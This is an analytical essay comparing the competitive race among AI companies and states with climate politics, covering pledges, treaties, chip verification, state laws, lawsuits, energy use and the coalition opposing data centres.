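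This is how people should behave in a stag hunt, where one hunter's commitment reassures the others. But an endorsement requires no action, and International Business Times notes that the companies kept releasing products in early October. That is only weak evidence of bad faith, because one of the products, Claude Haiku 5.5, was a cheaper model for everyday use, and Amodei had asked for slower progress at the frontier rather than fewer products.

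On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed that each should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to check its safeguards, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. AI Central, a critic of the companies, points out that the accord was voluntary, set no deadlines or penalties, and mostly described controls the companies already had. Like the Paris Agreement, the accord was easy to sign because it demanded so little.

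Anthropic gave up more with its decisions in November. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also reports that smaller experiments continued. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile post and not the best source. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for Google.

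Tech Trenches doubts how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. In October, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it later presented to the public as leadership on safety. False statements to investors carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but a rival can't easily check what.

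Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long. One company's waiting period is weak evidence, but it fits Kennard and Schnakenberg's point that free-riding leads to too little action rather than none.

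Amodei gives a reason why a company would go first on safety. He tells new employees who joined Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It resembles Hale's catalytic cooperation, because the first company gains recruits and its example makes others more willing to follow. Amodei accepts that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and thinks even Anthropic's own safety standards fall far short.

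Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though someone who thinks capital forces companies to race might have expected them to fall. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise. Anthropic had also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

By early December, leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits or regulation, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. No new law had followed. Like the potteries that petitioned for a child labour law, the companies were asking for a rule to bind them all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects instead that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A company could have both motives, and we can't tell from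 its public statements which is stronger.

### States that race without shareholders

A technology race doesn't require private ownership. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it competed with the United States to build nuclear weapons and rockets. If the government took over American AI companies, it would still worry about China. Amodei gives that worry as a reason against any pause. In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back.

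Someone who blames capitalism can reply that companies help to create the rivalry between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on using copyrighted material by warning that such rules would help China win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers went from trying to prevent misuse of AI in general to focusing on China, and came to treat American companies' pursuit of AGI as part of the contest with China. From October 2022, they also restricted exports to slow China down.

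The reversal of some controls on chip exports in 2025 supports this reply. According to Phenomenal World (2025), former officials protested that the reversal would endanger America's economic and military lead. A government that cared only about security would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips, so concern for chipmakers' profits may have influenced the decision. Alternatively, Phenomenal World suggests that the administration may have changed its mind about how best to compete with China.

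The reply is more convincing for the United States than for the Soviet Union. As with Soviet pollution, if pressure from capitalist rivals is to blame, then the cause is rivalry between states, and changing who owns the laboratories would not end that rivalry.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Alibaba's plan, however, suggests that at least one Chinese company is trying to build something similar. If the Chinese government is less committed, American companies may mainly be racing one another and citing China as a reason not to stop, much as opponents of California's climate targets did.

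Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a way to test whether China would slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so a pause that ended without a deal could use up much of it.

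## Which climate strategies carry over to AI

Lifland wants the United States to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Each country would need a way to check on the other and a reason to stay in the agreement. Climate treaties have mostly lacked both. City pledges, lawsuits and carbon footprints each depended on different conditions, and AI meets some of these better than others.

### Treaties and clubs

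The Montreal Protocol worked partly because a few companies made most CFCs and members could refuse to trade with countries that had not joined. A few governments can similarly keep a country from buying advanced chips, although nobody can keep it from using the atmosphere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the chip supply is. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

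Finding chips that already exist is harder. A facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and can usually be identified by its cooling equipment. One program for spotting data centres found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Inspectors inside a known data centre can compare its power draw with what its declared chips should need, one of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner, enough to fill a hundred hidden facilities with 10,000 chips each.

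How much a hidden facility matters depends on the treaty's limit. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak.

| Limit on operations in one training run | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years |

Published proposals to limit AI computing power range from strict to loose. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would shut down chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A looser limit is easier to enforce, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, until violators could break it with hardware small enough to hide. Climate inspectors don't have this problem, because coal plants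 remain too large to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technical obstacles, but the legal and political ones may be greater. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that unless countries can switch off one another's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Paris Agreement also relies mostly on reputation. An AI treaty would also need a way to relax its limits if research made more capable systems safe. Finke recommends a fixed period for a new organisation to work out the conditions, and a requirement that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so this notice would give other countries time to respond.

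The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, and its experience shows how much exclusion depends on politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed only in November. The controls exist to keep America ahead, whereas a climate club would admit any country that accepted its rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it may buy because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China succeeds, the threat of exclusion will no longer put pressure on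 it.

The U.S. and Chinese governments are at least talking. In September they agreed to hold regular exchanges, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

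*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the UN climate convention as an example of a framework convention, which leaves the details to later protocols. The ozone treaties had the same form and succeeded, so the form doesn't explain the climate talks' failures. The rule that countries must decide by consensus explains more of them, and an AI agreement could avoid that rule by starting with the few countries that have the AI chips.

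### Laws without a treaty

Governments have followed Ostrom's advice not to wait for a global agreement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Some scholars quoted in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) expect international AI governance to develop in the same way, as a "regime complex" of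 overlapping institutions.

Local laws may achieve more on AI than they did on climate. A city's climate pledge covers only its own small share of emissions, and a factory can move to avoid a carbon price. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they would be reluctant to give up customers in California or the EU. When a company publishes a safety plan for one state, every other government can read it too. However, these laws mostly require companies to plan and report, not to slow down. Many companies let their emissions targets lapse without saying so, and they could do the same with safety plans unless someone checks.

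Supporters of state laws also value them as experiments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

American cities lost the power to ban gas connections when their states overruled them, and the federal government could override state AI laws in the same way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*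 (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a milder proposal in the House. Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place.

In November the National Governors Association proposed that Washington should oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. This is close to Ostrom's principle of nesting local bodies inside wider ones. It also accounts for the limited reach of state laws, since Illinois can require an audit of a company in Chicago but not of a laboratory in Hangzhou that sells nothing in the state.

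### Suing and auditing the producers

To win damages from an oil company for a flood, a plaintiff has to show that the company's emissions, mixed in the atmosphere with everyone else's, caused a small share of it. Some AI harms can be traced more directly to one company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. They still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death, but they don't have to divide the blame among dozens of producers.

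Liability works less well for the disasters that worry safety advocates most. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reports, and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. A government could use that power before anyone was hurt.

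The campaign against Exxon drew much of its force from evidence that the company had hidden what it knew about climate change, whereas AI executives have mostly discussed the dangers of AI publicly. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. An "AI companies knew" campaign would therefore reveal little. Such public statements might still help plaintiffs, who could use them to prove that a company knew of the danger without spending years obtaining its internal documents.

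Campaigners may gain more by exposing differences between what executives say and what their companies do. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that none of the executives calling for a slower pace had named a model they would delay. Anthropic has since delayed one. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation. Some oil companies similarly endorsed a carbon tax while fighting actual climate laws.

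Undisclosed incidents are another possible parallel. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before, and that the company told its staff but not the public. House and Senate Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. One undisclosed break-in is far less than decades of misleading advertisements, so the comparison with Exxon will depend on whether investigators find a pattern of nondisclosure.

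### Energy and water per prompt

Chatbot users have their own version of the carbon footprint. In 2023 researchers in California and Texas estimated that GPT-3, an early model, used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 answers. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about five drops of water. Newer chips and models explain part of the difference, but Google also left out the water that power stations use and the energy used in training.

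On Google's figure, someone who sent 100 prompts a day would use about 9 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what an average American home uses. Giving up chatbots would save very little electricity, but AI as a whole may still use a lot. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day, and its chief executive put the average at 0.34 watt-hours per prompt. That works out to an average of about 35 megawatts, while companies are building single data centres of 1,000 megawatts or more. Most of that capacity must be for something other than short text prompts, such as training, video, long tasks by AI agents, or customers the companies hope to win.

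BP encouraged its customers to worry about their own emissions. With AI, critics first counted the footprint of individual use, and companies responded with small figures to reassure customers. In both cases, attention shifts from the company's total to the individual. Campaigners in New Jersey focused on total demand instead and appealed to the governor, who can act on it. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition of 60+ Groups Urge N.J. Governor to Pause Data Center Construction*, more than 60 groups cited a utility's forecast that data centres' demand in the state could grow from 785 to 3,084 megawatts in five years.

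### Who has the computing power

The climate convention could place the largest demands on rich countries because the largest emitters were also the most able to pay. AI meets this condition even more clearly. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman reports that the United States has 74 percent of the world's computing power, China 14, Europe less than 7 and all other countries less than 5. About 70 percent of people live in those other countries.

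Some of AI's harm already falls on people in poor countries. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. People in these countries would also suffer from an uncontrolled AI that they had no part in building. But many of their governments want more computing power as well as protection, just as India wanted room for economic growth as well as compensation in climate negotiations.

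The form of an AI agreement would therefore affect its fairness. A worldwide halt to new data centres would preserve each country's current share, much as Kyoto gave the largest allowances to the countries that had emitted most. A limit on the size of each training run would let India or Brazil catch up to that limit. Finke assumes that NATO members and China would sign first and then press other countries to join. Those countries would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as access to chips, just as poorer countries received money under the Montreal Protocol.

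### Pause and acceleration, degrowth and ecomodernism

People who want to pause AI, like supporters of degrowth, want less of something others call progress. Those who want to accelerate it share the ecomodernists' confidence that better technology will solve the problems technology creates.

Naomi Klein comes closest to connecting the two debates. In an interview with Alix Dunn, published in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she says the competition to build ever larger models is incompatible with climate goals, because rival companies all build the same enormous data centres. She prefers smaller systems trained on carefully chosen data, for purposes such as medical research and reviving languages. Like degrowth, this would shrink some activities and keep others. She also describes a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state. She argues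 that gas producers were losing customers to cheap solar power until data centres gave them a new market.

Klein says that the world can leave fossil fuels or build for AI, but "can't do both". This seems too strong if data centres will use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, though in some places they could keep old gas and coal plants running. She also thinks that companies have built far more than customers want and are selling the rest to governments afraid of being left behind. Bregman counters that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from 1 billion dollars in January 2025 to 45 billion in May 2026.

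Pausing AI only partly resembles degrowth. Supporters of a pause usually expect it to end, and an economy could keep growing during one by making better use of existing models. AI would also keep improving under a limit on computing power, through better algorithms and data. Cutting emissions helps by itself, whereas a year without larger models reduces the danger only if people use that time to make AI safer or to prepare for it. Green growth can rely on solar panels that already work, but nobody has yet shown how to keep a superintelligence under control.

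The two sides in the AI debate also overlap more than the comparison suggests. Bregman wants safety institutes and an international treaty, but also far more data centres in Europe.

### Who has joined forces

Opposition to data centres has become a mass movement. The share of Americans opposed to a local data centre rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, though trackers disagree about the exact count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

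Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress. But in a poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Climate groups were quick to join the opposition to data centers. In June, more than 500 organisations, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium in a letter organised by Food & Water Watch. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* reports that they launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day. In Seattle, the climate group 350 Seattle and the local Democratic Socialists of America held public meetings together, and the city later adopted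 a moratorium, according to Truthdig's *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America*.

Labour is divided over data centres. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols 2026) reports that the electricians' union and several other building unions have formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank to oppose moratoriums. The unions have good reason, since by one estimate about a third of data centre construction is unionised, three times the rate for construction as a whole. Office workers whose jobs AI may replace have the opposite interest. The building unions resemble the miners' union that opposed Kyoto, except that electricians can also find work on hospitals or wind farms.

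AI ethics critics and safety advocates have a longer quarrel. When safety advocates called for a six-month pause in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors replied that the proposal focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Klein writes in the same tradition as these critics when she mocks attempts to "summon a digital god". People who think AI is overhyped and people who think it could kill everyone can both vote against a data centre, but they will not easily agree on what a treaty should forbid.

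Some politicians have connected the two causes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until the country has AI safeguards. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Companies could separate the causes again by compensating residents. In the Alliance's own poll in Ohio, 67 percent of respondents viewed data centres unfavourably and 18 percent favourably, but opinion reversed when companies promised low electricity bills, jobs and tax revenue. A company that ran a quiet data centre and paid for its power might satisfy the neighbours without making its AI models any safer.

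Blocking construction may also just move it elsewhere. Bregman argues that companies stopped in California will build in Texas, and if stopped there, in Abu Dhabi. This is the leakage problem, and it could be worse for AI than for emissions, because a company that loses a site still has its chips. But companies can also run short of sites. Texas has about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, and its governor-elect campaigned for a moratorium.

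Klein calls the fight over AI the "most unifying struggle" she has seen, because it brings workers together with environmentalists and crosses party lines. Building unions are an obvious exception, but she is right about the parties. Even most Republicans oppose new data centres in their own communities, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

The same evidence supports the opposing view, that blaming capitalism would narrow the movement. A Republican who dislikes a noisy data centre may leave a campaign that also wants public ownership of industry. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed it, though they would have been very unlikely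 to agree on a statement about who should own industry.

The Green New Deal lost Republican support, which gives some weight to this worry, but adding social policies to climate plans also attracted voters. Criticising particular companies seems less risky than criticising capitalism. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural Texans understood that the people closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers". His argument is about tax breaks, and a conservative can accept it. None of the November measures concerned public ownership of the data centres.
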